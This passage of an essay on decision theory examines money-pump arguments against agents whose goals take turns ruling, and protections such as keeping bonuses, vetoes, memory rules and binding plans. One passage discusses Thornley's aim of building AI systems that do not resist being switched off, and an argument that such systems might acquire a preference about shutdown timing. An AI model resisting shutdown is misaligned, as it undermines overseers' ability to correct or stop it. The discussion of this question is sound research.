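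Rabinowicz answers that an agent firmly confident in itself could dismiss one or two lapses as isolated. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that not every agent has such confidence, and that two mistakes in a row would look more like a tendency than a coincidence. Dougherty also says Rabinowicz wrongly declared this pump immune to the objection. That seems to be a misreading, because Rabinowicz's remark was about the standard pump, in which only the last choice comes after a mistake.

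Dougherty's own pump needs no predictions. In his example, Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences among the flavours form a cycle. The three-goal agent is in the same position if it owns one each of A, B and C and their scores simply add up to (4, 4, 4). The adversary offers to swap an A for a B, a B for a C, and a C for an A, for 0.1 each. The first swap raises feeding by 2.9 and lowers no score by more than 2.1, whichever of the other swaps the agent accepts. The other two swaps are equally attractive. The agent therefore accepts all three and ends up with one of each again, but with every score 0.3 lower.

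One of two limits Dougherty points out is that the argument works only if the agent's preference between two goods doesn't depend on how much it already has. It doesn't work on someone whose preferences cycle over single pints but stop cycling once they have two or more. It also wouldn't work on many hungry animals, since a second meal is worth less to them than the first.

The other limit is that the choices must not influence each other. If accepting one swap would cause the agent to accept all three, and refusing one would cause it to refuse all three, it should compare making all three swaps with making none, and refuse.

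The philosopher John Cantwell also tried to do without backward induction. In his set-up, the agent first picks one of three branches, and whichever it picks, it ends up paying for something that another branch would have given it for free. But the agent may prefer the final outcome to the one it started with, so it may not have lost anything and the adversary may not have made a profit.

### Paying the adversary to go away

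*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) keeps backward induction but avoids the objection to it. The agent has A, and the adversary announces three offers: first, to pay 0.1 and keep A; second, to swap A for C; and third, to swap A for B. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
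| Third: B for A | B | A | accept |
| Second: C for A | C | B | accept |
| First: pay to keep A | A, one fee paid | C | accept |

The agent would take B at the third offer. It prefers C to B, so it would take C at the second offer. And it prefers A to C even after paying, because safety would gain 2.9 while drinking would lose only 2.1. The agent therefore pays for A at the start, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

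A naive agent does better than one that foresees the later offers, which pays only because of its foresight. The naive agent sees no reason to pay for what it already has, refuses C because it prefers A, and then accepts B. It ends up with B, which it prefers to A, without paying anything.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the agent never has to trust itself after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove the result by contradiction:

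- Suppose it were rational to refuse both the first offer and the second. At the second offer, the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally at the third, so it would expect to get B. But it prefers C to B, so refusing the second offer can't be rational.
- Suppose it were rational to refuse just the first offer. The agent would then expect to take C at the second. But it prefers A minus the fee to C, so refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

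No such proof works for the adversary who keeps asking, because the recommended first choice leads to more choices, and nothing rules out the agent believing that it would choose badly later.

Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had come close to this design. There, an agent forgoes a free gain by turning down a series of swaps that would have returned what it started with plus a bonus, but nobody profits.

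The adversary can raise the price by announcing more offers. For the three-goal agent, it can add three more expensive offers to the front of the list: A for 0.4, C for 0.3 and B for 0.2. The agent prefers each of these to the offer that follows it, so it now pays 0.4 immediately to keep A. Ten such sets of three would raise the price to 3.1, which leaves A with a negative score on every goal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version with steps of one cent, in which the agent pays just over a million dollars. The list has about 100 million offers, but the agent accepts the first, so the adversary never has to make the rest.

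The adversary may not need to own B or C. Suppose the agent thinks the later offers will come with probability p, and that otherwise it will keep A. Paying 0.1 then has an expected gain of 3p − 0.1 in terms of safety and an expected loss of 2p + 0.1 in terms of drinking. The gain is larger than the loss if p is above 0.2, and the agent then pays, so a bluff can succeed even when the agent thinks the later offers are fairly unlikely.

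An agent with a fixed ranking never pays in such a case. At the last offer it takes whichever outcome it ranks higher, so it ends up with something at least as good as A. Refusing any earlier offer therefore leads to something at least as good as A, while A minus a fee is worse. An agent that adds up its scores is thus safe from the pump, and so is the highest-score agent as long as every outcome is certain.

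### What if the agent weighs every outcome at once?

In the calculation above, the agent compares outcomes two at a time. At the first offer, for instance, it compares A minus the fee with C, because it predicts that refusing leads to C. But a designer could have the agent apply its goals to every outcome it could still reach. The agent would then look for whichever of the four outcomes has the smallest worst loss.

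| | A | A, one fee paid | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding's loss | 3 | 3.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Drinking's loss | 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety's loss | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest loss | 3 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 |

A minus the fee is never the best option, because A is always 0.1 better. The other three options, A, B and C, tie. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a justified choice from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. The three-goal agent's cycle is benign by this definition, because the agent can justify choosing any of A, B and C.

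An agent that chooses this way won't pay the adversary to go away, but it may not carry out its plan. Suppose it decides to keep A and refuses the first two offers. At the third offer, only A and B are left, so feeding is the ruling goal and the agent takes B. It loses nothing by changing its plan here, but in the standard pump it can lose a lot. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a planner that intends to stop after two swaps, makes them, and then makes the third because its original holding is no longer available for free. So an adversary who knows how an agent plans can choose a pump that works against that kind of planning.

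The agent could also combine the two approaches, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls self-regulation. The agent predicts its later choices and, where it can, avoids any option that might lead to an outcome it would not have chosen from the whole set. It would not have chosen A minus the fee, so it refuses to pay and ends up with C.

Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction still applies to such an agent. This objection is not quite convincing, because the proof assumes that the agent should prefer whichever option leads to the better of two results, and that assumption contradicts self-regulation. His stronger reply is a pump in which every option leads to something the agent would not have chosen.

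Suppose the three-goal agent has a ticket that gives A, B or C with equal probability, so its expected score is about 1.33 on each goal. The adversary offers to go away for 0.1. If the agent refuses, the adversary will wait for the draw and then offer, for 0.2, to swap the prize for the next outcome in the cycle. The agent knows that it will accept the swap whichever prize it wins. If it wins A, for example, swapping to B will raise feeding by 2.8 and lower no score by more than 2.2.

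After these swaps, A, B and C are still equally likely, so refusing leaves the agent with an average of 1.13 per goal. Paying now leaves it with 1.23. Keeping the ticket and paying nothing would be better than either, but the agent can't count on doing that. It therefore pays 0.1. Foresight helps a little, since a naive agent would refuse to pay 0.1 and then pay 0.2.

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) raises a complication about gambles against an earlier argument by Gustafsson about people who overlook small differences. Such a person might be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefer A to C. These preferences don't form the kind of cycle that an adversary can pump directly, so Gustafsson combined the three options into gambles that do. Each gamble gives a different prize in each of three possible events.

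Mongin replies that the event can change how much the prizes matter. A rock climber doesn't know how fit he will be next year. He will find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull if he is in excellent shape, and equally horrible if he is in poor shape. He will prefer one to another only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will notice only the largest difference in height. If his fitness decides which mountain he gets, he has just one strict preference among the gambles, so there is no cycle.

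This objection doesn't affect the three-goal agent's preferences among A, B and C, which form a cycle without any gambles. But it could affect the ticket pump. If the event that decided the prize also changed the agent's needs, the agent might no longer want the swap the adversary was threatening to offer.

### Two contexts and no cycle

An adversary can also charge the agent to withdraw an offer, even when the agent's choices never cycle within any one context. Suppose the agent's plain kettle scores 2 for looks and 5 for speed, and a copper kettle scores 4 for looks and 1 for speed. The agent's ruling goal is speed at home and looks in the shop. While the agent is at home, the seller tells it that tomorrow in the shop it can swap its kettle for the copper one for free. The seller will withdraw this offer for a fee of 1.

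| Agent | Today | Tomorrow | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | refuses to pay | swaps | (4, 1) |
| Foresighted | pays 1 | gets no offer | (1, 4) |
| One that refused both times | refuses to pay | refuses to swap | (2, 5) |

The foresighted agent knows that it will want the copper kettle tomorrow. Today it cares only about speed, so it pays a fee of 1 to prevent a swap that would lose it 4, and it would pay any fee below 4. This is a sure loss by the test of goal scores, because the agent has the same kettle and less of everything else. The naive agent expects to refuse the swap, so it won't pay to prevent it. It ends up with the copper kettle, but this change doesn't count as a loss.

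In an earlier section, this agent avoided paying to swap its kettle for the copper one and back because it foresaw the later offers. The seller still gets money from the agent by selling it a way to avoid the swap.

The present-biased agent with a claim to 30 on Wednesday can be exploited in the same way. On Monday it would pay almost 2 to stop a trader from offering it 16 on Tuesday for the claim.

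Even the highest-score agent can end up paying to avoid an offer it would accept, if the offer depends on chance. Suppose it has the snack, which scores (0.6, 0). The adversary will flip a coin, then offer to swap the snack for a meal at (1, 0) if it lands heads or water at (0, 1) if it lands tails. The agent will accept either swap, because its best score will rise from 0.6 to 1. Before the flip, however, the expected scores from swapping are only (0.5, 0.5), so the agent prefers to keep the snack and will pay almost 0.1 to prevent the offer.

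If the seller of kettles repeats the threat and demands another payment before each trip to the shop, a foresighted agent adds up all the demands it expects. It pays the first only if they total less than 4, which is how much speed favours the plain kettle. An agent that thinks each demand is the last will keep paying.

But a seller who announces a longer series of offers in advance can get past that limit. In the example below, the agent alternates between home and the shop, and accepting any offer ends the series. The last two columns give the score on that day's ruling goal.

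| Day | Winning goal | Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | speed | keep the plain kettle for 8 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | looks | get the copper kettle for 5 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | speed | keep the plain kettle for 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | looks | get the copper kettle for 1 | 3 | 2 |

On the fourth day, the agent would pay 1 for the copper kettle. To prevent that, it would pay 4 on the third day to keep the plain one. To prevent that, it would pay 5 for the copper kettle on the second day. So it pays 8 on the first day and ends up with (−6, −3), although it could have kept (2, 5) by refusing four times. The seller can raise the price without limit by adding more pairs of days to the front of the list. This is the two-context counterpart of the million-dollar pump.

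### Exploitation or a price for commitment?

These agents may not be making a mistake. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 2002 that an agent facing the adversary who keeps asking never chooses an option worse than another it has. At the first offer, the agent can decide whether to accept that offer, but it can only predict how it will answer the later ones. Since refusing everything isn't one of its options, Levi regards the fees as a tax on cyclic preferences rather than a sign of irrationality.

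Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies by changing the example. Suppose the agent could decide on the whole series at the start, but deals with each offer as it comes. It would still lose its money, but now it would have had a better option. Rabinowicz concludes that pumps work only on agents that decide piecemeal. An agent that wants the convenience of deciding one thing at a time has a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but this doesn't show that the preferences are irrational in themselves.

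*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying at the first offer is sensible given the agent's preferences, but argues that the preferences themselves are at fault. The only reason the agent can't count on keeping A is that its preferences form a cycle. This reply is much less persuasive for the agent with two contexts, because its rankings at home and in the shop are each consistent. If something is wrong with this agent, it is the way control passes from one goal to the other.

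Rabinowicz compares such an agent to a married couple who share their belongings but trade separately. Each may have consistent preferences, yet a trader can profit by selling one swap to the wife, the next to the husband and a third to the wife. If the wife foresaw the later offers and could end the series by refusing, she would turn down the first swap. But she might also pay the trader not to visit while only her husband was at home. It would be strange to call her irrational for that, though the couple would be better off if they could agree on a policy.

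Rabinowicz also describes a person who expects to be a worse judge of evidence later. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her into giving a certain claim a probability of only one half. If that happens, she thinks the claim will really have a probability of three quarters. A bookmaker sells her two bets today:

- She pays 1 for a bet that returns 5 if the brainwashing happens.
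- She pays 15 for a bet that returns 20 if the claim is true. She gets her 15 back if there is no brainwashing.

Both prices are fair given her present beliefs. If the brainwashing doesn't happen, she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. If it does, she gains 4 on that bet but loses 5 on the second, which she sells back for 10 because that price now seems fair to her. She is 1 worse off in either case.

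Foresight doesn't protect her if the bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to each bet and will make the later offer regardless of what she does today. She knows that she will accept that offer, so refusing today's bets would only lose her the bonuses. But expecting brainwashing is not irrational if she has good evidence for it. Rabinowicz concludes that an agent can be exploitable without being irrational. He admits that the comparison with cyclic preferences can be challenged, because an agent with such preferences expects them to stay the same. The comparison fits the agent with two contexts better, since that agent expects to judge differently tomorrow.

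A defender of cyclic preferences can add that money-pump arguments risk begging the question. If we assume that nobody should end up with one thing while preferring another that they could have had, every possible choice from a cycle is wrong before any money changes hands. That is a good objection to some versions of the argument. But unlike A, B and C, A minus a fee is worse for every goal than another option, namely A, so one can criticise the payment without assuming anything about how the goals should share control.

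Whether the fee is fair also depends on whether the seller created the threat. If the shop would display the copper kettle anyway, somebody who keeps the agent away from it provides a service, as Ulysses' crew did by tying him to the mast. If the seller arranges the display only to charge for taking it down, the agent gets nothing it wouldn't have had without the seller. Yet the agent makes the same calculation in both cases, because it only compares what will happen if it pays with what will happen if it doesn't.

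The agent can check whether the seller would carry out the threat. A seller who gave up a copper kettle for a plain one might lose money on the swap. If the agent knows this, and knows that the seller has no reputation to protect, it can refuse to pay.

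## Agents that remember, hold on or bind themselves

A foresighted agent can still lose money, because it will accept some later offer that it now wishes it would refuse. A designer could help it refuse by making it favour what it already has, give every goal a veto, remember what it has turned down, or commit itself to a plan. Each of these can stop both the three-goal cycle and the kettle pump, but each has a drawback, usually that the agent misses beneficial trades.

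### A bonus for keeping

Each swap in the three-goal cycle, from A = (0, 1, 3) to B = (3, 0, 1) to C = (1, 3, 0) and back to A, gains 3 for one goal and costs no goal more than 2. Suppose the agent now swaps only if the largest gain exceeds the largest loss by more than a bonus k. The margin in the cycle is 1, so a bonus of 1 or more stops it, even if the swaps are free. A smaller bonus only limits the fees. The agent pays a fee f if

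3 − f > 2 + f + k, which is the same as f < (1 − k)/2.

A bonus of 0.6, for example, lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.2.

Persisting with the current activity can be useful even when there is no adversary. Girard and colleagues built a robot whose selection mechanism imitates the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, and tested it on a survival task in a laboratory. It dithered less and used less energy than a robot with ordinary winner-take-all selection, partly because it tended to persist. The hungry and thirsty mice that repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time may benefit in the same way.

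The drawback is that the agent misses small gains. With a bonus of 1, it refuses a free swap that would raise every score by 0.9. An adversary can also easily overcome a fixed bonus by raising the stakes. If it trades in things ten times as valuable, each swap in the cycle wins by 10, which is more than the bonus.

A proportional margin avoids both problems. Suppose an agent with three goals accepts a swap only if the largest gain is more than twice the largest loss. At most two goals can lose, so their combined loss is less than the gain. Every swap the agent accepts therefore raises the total of its scores, so no series of single offers can pump it. It also accepts any swap that helps one goal and hurts none. But it refuses a swap that gains 5 for drinking and loses 3 for feeding. The margin also has to grow with the number of goals, so the house robot, with eight goals, would need a gain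 of more than seven times the largest loss.

A proportional margin can't help when the context gives the losing goals no weight. The agent with two kettles prefers the copper one by 2 for its looks at the shelf, and the plain one by 4 for its speed on the list. A fixed bonus of 2 stops it from paying for the copper kettle. But the seller can hand over the copper kettle with a gift worth 0.5, then charge almost 2 for the swap back. To prevent this, the bonuses on the two trades must add up to at least 6, the total change in value between the contexts, so a fixed bonus must be at least 3. With that bonus, the agent would refuse a free kettle that was 2.9 better for both looks and speed.

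### A veto for every goal

The second protection lets any goal block a trade. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent that works like a committee, accepting a change only if it lowers no member's score. For example, if one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but it will trade either for a pizza with both.

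Every swap in the three-goal cycle lowers two scores, so the committee rejects all of them. No other series of offers can pump the agent either, because no swap it accepts lowers any score. The agent doesn't need foresight for this. It also keeps its plain kettle, as long as speed still counts when the agent is in front of the shelf.

A reader's comment on *Why Subagents?* shows why that condition matters. It describes a committee in which a member loses its power once it gets what it wants. When the agent has pepperoni, the pepperoni lover can no longer object to mushrooms, and when it has mushrooms, the mushroom lover can't object to pepperoni, so the cycle returns. Hunger and thirst behave in much the same way, since eating reduces hunger. And if thirst gives drinks a score of 0 while hunger rules, it won't object when the agent sells its last drink for a crumb. For its veto to help, a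 goal has to vote based on what it will need later.

Economists describe a similar rule as a reasonable way to deal with options that are hard to compare. In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) argues that agents with incomplete judgments or intransitive choices can protect themselves by keeping what they have unless offered a clear improvement. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, also defends keeping the status quo when two options have no common measure. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) contrasts this account of keeping the status quo with the usual explanation in behavioural economics, that people's preferences change with what they own. On that view, a person who owns a mug and the same person without it are in effect two agents, and nobody can say whether a trade made the person better or worse off.

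Vetoes make an agent give up more than a modest bonus does. An agent that holds (10, 0) will refuse (9, 9), and even (9.9, 100). What it ends up with depends heavily on what it started with. If it starts with nothing, a veto doesn't determine what it should do. An animal halfway between a meadow and a spring can't just stay where it is, even if its goal of feeding vetoes the spring and its goal of drinking vetoes the meadow.

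### Should the goals trade their vetoes?

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee throws anything away. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine sharing a pizza, with these scores:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could do better by each giving up one veto.

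For example, suppose David and John either have mushroom and are offered anchovy, or have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, with equal probability. If they keep their vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they both give up their vetoes in advance, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

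The bargain can fail if one situation is more common than the other. Suppose the second comes up three times in four. David then averages 2.5 with vetoes but only 2.25 without them, because he loses his anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, the pair get anchovy as often as they did with vetoes, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. This raises David's average to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

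Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. Such an agent gains by filling in the missing preferences, and once no such gains remain, it has a single ranking. They add that an outsider could earn a fee for arranging the contract, so a trader may be able to profit honestly from a committee even though nobody can pump it.

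They also list several weaknesses. Their committee ignores later offers while it trades but considers them when it signs the contract. Accepting a worse pizza might sometimes be worthwhile because somebody will later swap it for a much better one, and the value of accepting it changes as time runs out. If David and John expect different offers, they may not find odds they both like.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that an agent can be safe from money pumps and still pass up certain gains, as the committee does.

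The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the vetoes cause the problem, not the missing preferences. The committee judges each trade as if it were the last. An agent that knew it could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni could make both trades without deciding how much it likes anchovy. Wentworth answered that agents often don't know which trades are coming. Thornley responded that the agent can treat uncertain trades as a gamble, and that if it has no idea it could have had pepperoni, missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

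Thornley accepts that a designer who can see further than the agent might still want to fill in the agent's preferences. A winner-take-all robot reacts to each offer as it comes, so its designer is in that position, and filling in the robot's preferences looks worthwhile. The most obvious way to fill them in is to add up the scores with fixed weights.

### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley's own protection uses memory. The agent never chooses anything that it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

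Thornley designed this rule for agents with gaps in their preferences. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but after both they are a dollar poorer. Under the rule, they would keep the album after the first swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, which they already turned down.

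If strict preferences are transitive and the agent foresees its options, the rule never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule excludes Y, so the agent must choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

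That proof fails for the three-goal cycle. The agent pays 0.1 to swap A for B, and so turns down A. When the adversary offers C, the rule forbids the swap because the agent prefers A to C. The agent therefore stops at B after one fee, as a foresighted agent would. But the agent prefers C to B, so the rule overrides one of its preferences.

The rule can also leave the agent with no permitted choice. If the adversary offers C again, the agent can't take it, because C is worse than A, which the agent turned down first. It also can't keep B, because B is worse than C, which it just turned down. The rule works with cycles only if it restricts the swaps the agent accepts and always lets it keep what it has. Then it stops the agent from paying fees to get back something it used to hold.

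In the kettle example, the rule lets the agent buy the copper kettle at the shelf but stops it from paying to switch back to the plain one when it reads the list. The agent loses one fee and keeps a kettle that is slow to boil. The same would happen if the agent had bought the copper kettle by mistake, because it couldn't pay anything to undo the purchase.

A weaker rule, which would override fewer preferences, is to refuse a swap only if it leaves the agent worse off for some goal, and better off for none, than something it used to hold. On the three-goal cycle, the agent would then go on to C and refuse to return to A. But the adversary could get around this by offering A with a snack worth 0.4 to feeding. After three fees, the agent would have (0.1, 0.7, 2.7) instead of (0, 1, 3). The weaker rule allows this swap because feeding gains 0.1, but Thornley's rule forbids it because that gain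 is smaller than the 0.3 that drinking and safety each lose.

The agent also has to remember what it has consumed. An agent that trades its only drink for a meal, eats, and buys the drink back when it is thirsty ends up with the same drink but has paid two fees. If it compared only its possessions, Thornley's rule would stop it from buying the drink and leave it thirsty. It has to count the meal it ate as part of the result.

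*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the rule and proves that it protects agents from foreseeable losses, including in many cases involving chance. The proofs cover naive and foresighted agents. Resolute agents need no separate proof, because by definition they never carry out a plan that was worse than another when they chose it. But the proofs assume that no cycle contains a strict preference, so they don't apply to the three-goal agent.

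It also examines whether remembering past refusals would gradually give the agent a complete ranking. In one example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still doesn't prefer the hay. When an agent meets options it had never thought of, its past refusals may settle some later choices, but the paper proves a limit on how many.

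These gaps matter to Thornley because he hopes to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. He thinks a system with no preference between being switched off sooner or later won't give anything up to change the time. Wentworth and Lorell's argument would be a problem for this plan, because the system would have a reason to fill in the missing preference.

### Are there coherence theorems?

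This dispute is part of a larger one about "coherence theorems". Writers on AI safety often say these theorems prove that any agent will throw away things it values unless it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist.

The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. By this theorem, an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions, one of which is that the agent can rank any two gambles or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't cover losses. The complete class theorem does cover policies that are worse than some available alternative, but it assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking.

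A critic answered that money pumps can supply the missing steps. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, a trader can charge it a penny per swap. If it can't compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent won't object. Thornley replied that the first pump rules out only cycles, and that an agent will object to the second pump at the crucial moment if it remembers what it turned down.

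Thornley seems to be right on this point. The committee with vetoes has no complete ranking, yet no series of offers can lower any of its scores. An agent's safety from money pumps is therefore weak evidence that it has a complete ranking. But an agent whose choices cycle can still be money-pumped unless it has a memory or some other protection.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen answers money pumps with resolute choice. In the three-goal cycle, a resolute agent might plan to buy B and then refuse C, even though it prefers C to B. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such an agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action separately.

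Someone still has to explain why the agent would follow the plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the answer that the agent simply acts against its preference, and considers several others. The agent might change its preferences to match the plan, but the original preferences would still look faulty. It might make itself unable to depart from the plan, but this adds an option at the start that the original problem did not include, and an adversary can attach a price to it. If a binding plan costs the three-goal agent 0.3 and an adversary charges 0.1 to go away, paying the adversary is better for every goal.

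The agent might also come to care about keeping its word. Gustafsson objects that the agent's reasons for making the plan may no longer apply, and that deciding yesterday to do something is no reason to do it today.

The problem for a winner-take-all agent is that it plans under one goal and has to act under another. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen defends plans that the agent can justify both when it makes them and when it acts on them, because coordination saves resources that the agent values at both times. The kettle buyer could save something this way. When speed is its ruling goal, it pays 1 to prevent a free swap in the shop and ends up with (1, 4). If it could promise to refuse the swap when looks is its ruling goal, it would keep (2, 5), which is better by both goals.

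When looks is its ruling goal, the agent has a reason to keep that promise if the situation repeats. Suppose the agent gets a new plain kettle every month, and the seller makes the same threat each time. If the agent breaks the promise once and takes the copper kettle, it scores 4 for looks that month instead of 2. After that, when speed rules, the agent no longer expects to keep the promise and pays the seller every month, so it scores 1 for looks from then on instead of 2. Breaking the promise gains 2 once and loses 1 a month, which is a net loss for looks if at least three more months count in full.

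This agreement fails if the looks goal concerns only the present month, or if the agent knows in advance which month is the last. In the last month, the agent will take the copper kettle when looks rules, whatever happened before, so it will pay to prevent that when speed rules. When looks rules the month before, the agent therefore loses nothing by breaking its promise, and by backward induction the agreement fails from the first month.

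### Locks and keys

An agent that won't keep to its plan under its later goal can try to remove its chance to break the plan. It can leave its kettle with a friend before going to the shop, as savers put money into pension plans they can't withdraw from early. This works, but *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) points out that somebody who plans to watch one episode of a series in a coffee break seems to do better by stopping unaided than by paying for something that makes them stop.

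An adversary can profit by selling the agent a lock and then its key. At home, where speed is the ruling goal, the agent values swapping kettles at −4, so it will pay almost 4 for a lock that prevents the swap. In the shop, where looks are the ruling goal, it values the swap at +2, so it will pay almost 2 for the key. A naive agent buys both, makes the swap and ends up almost 6 poorer, although it could have had the copper kettle for free. The adversary can again earn at most the difference between the swap's values in the two contexts.

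A foresighted agent won't buy a lock if it knows the key will be on sale for less than 2. It needs a lock with no key, or one whose keyholder won't sell. Ulysses likewise needed a crew that would ignore his orders once he heard the song.

Even if the agent has a good lock, the adversary can extract money by threatening to sell it a key. Suppose the agent has locked up its kettle and the adversary learns to make a key. The adversary announces that it will sell the key in the shop tomorrow for 0.5. The agent knows that it will buy the key and swap kettles, which would reduce its speed score from 5 to 0.5. Today it will therefore pay almost 4.5 to keep the key off the market, which is more than it would have paid to avoid the free swap.

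### Do money-pump arguments forget the past?

Many of these protections depend on the past, and critics say that money-pump arguments unfairly ignore it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Critics say this assumes that agents have no memory, because an agent that remembered its earlier trades could avoid every money pump by refusing whichever trade would complete one.

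Gustafsson's agents can remember the past, but he holds that it gives them no reason to act differently. When the dean offers the candidate the original contract for a final $20, the candidate can no longer keep it for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats that lost chance as a sunk cost, which a rational person should ignore.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the assumption, arguing that in some decision problems an agent does better if it also considers branches it can no longer reach. It adds that an adversary may misunderstand what the agent wants. Someone who keeps paying $1 to move between two cities seems to go in circles, but may enjoy the journeys. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that people with incomplete preferences can have sensible reasons for behaviour that psychologists usually call anomalous, including keeping the status quo and considering sunk costs.

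Gustafsson's assumption is easier to defend as a claim about reasons than as a guide to building robots. A designer who wants a robot to keep its money doesn't have to settle whether the last refusal is rational, because a robot that remembers what it gave up will end up with more money than one that doesn't. But the assumption does describe most of the agents covered here. They score the options in front of them and keep no record of earlier trades, so a pump that relies on forgetting will work on them.

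Some of the protected agents are no longer purely winner-take-all. A bonus for keeping what the agent has leaves one goal in charge and only makes the agent less willing to swap. Vetoes end winner-take-all selection, since every losing goal can block the winner. Thornley's rule lets the winning goal determine the choice, but only among the options permitted by what the agent remembers. A resolute agent follows a goal that won earlier, which may have almost no support now. A lock doesn't change how the agent selects its goal, because looks still wins in the shop, but the agent can't get at the kettle.
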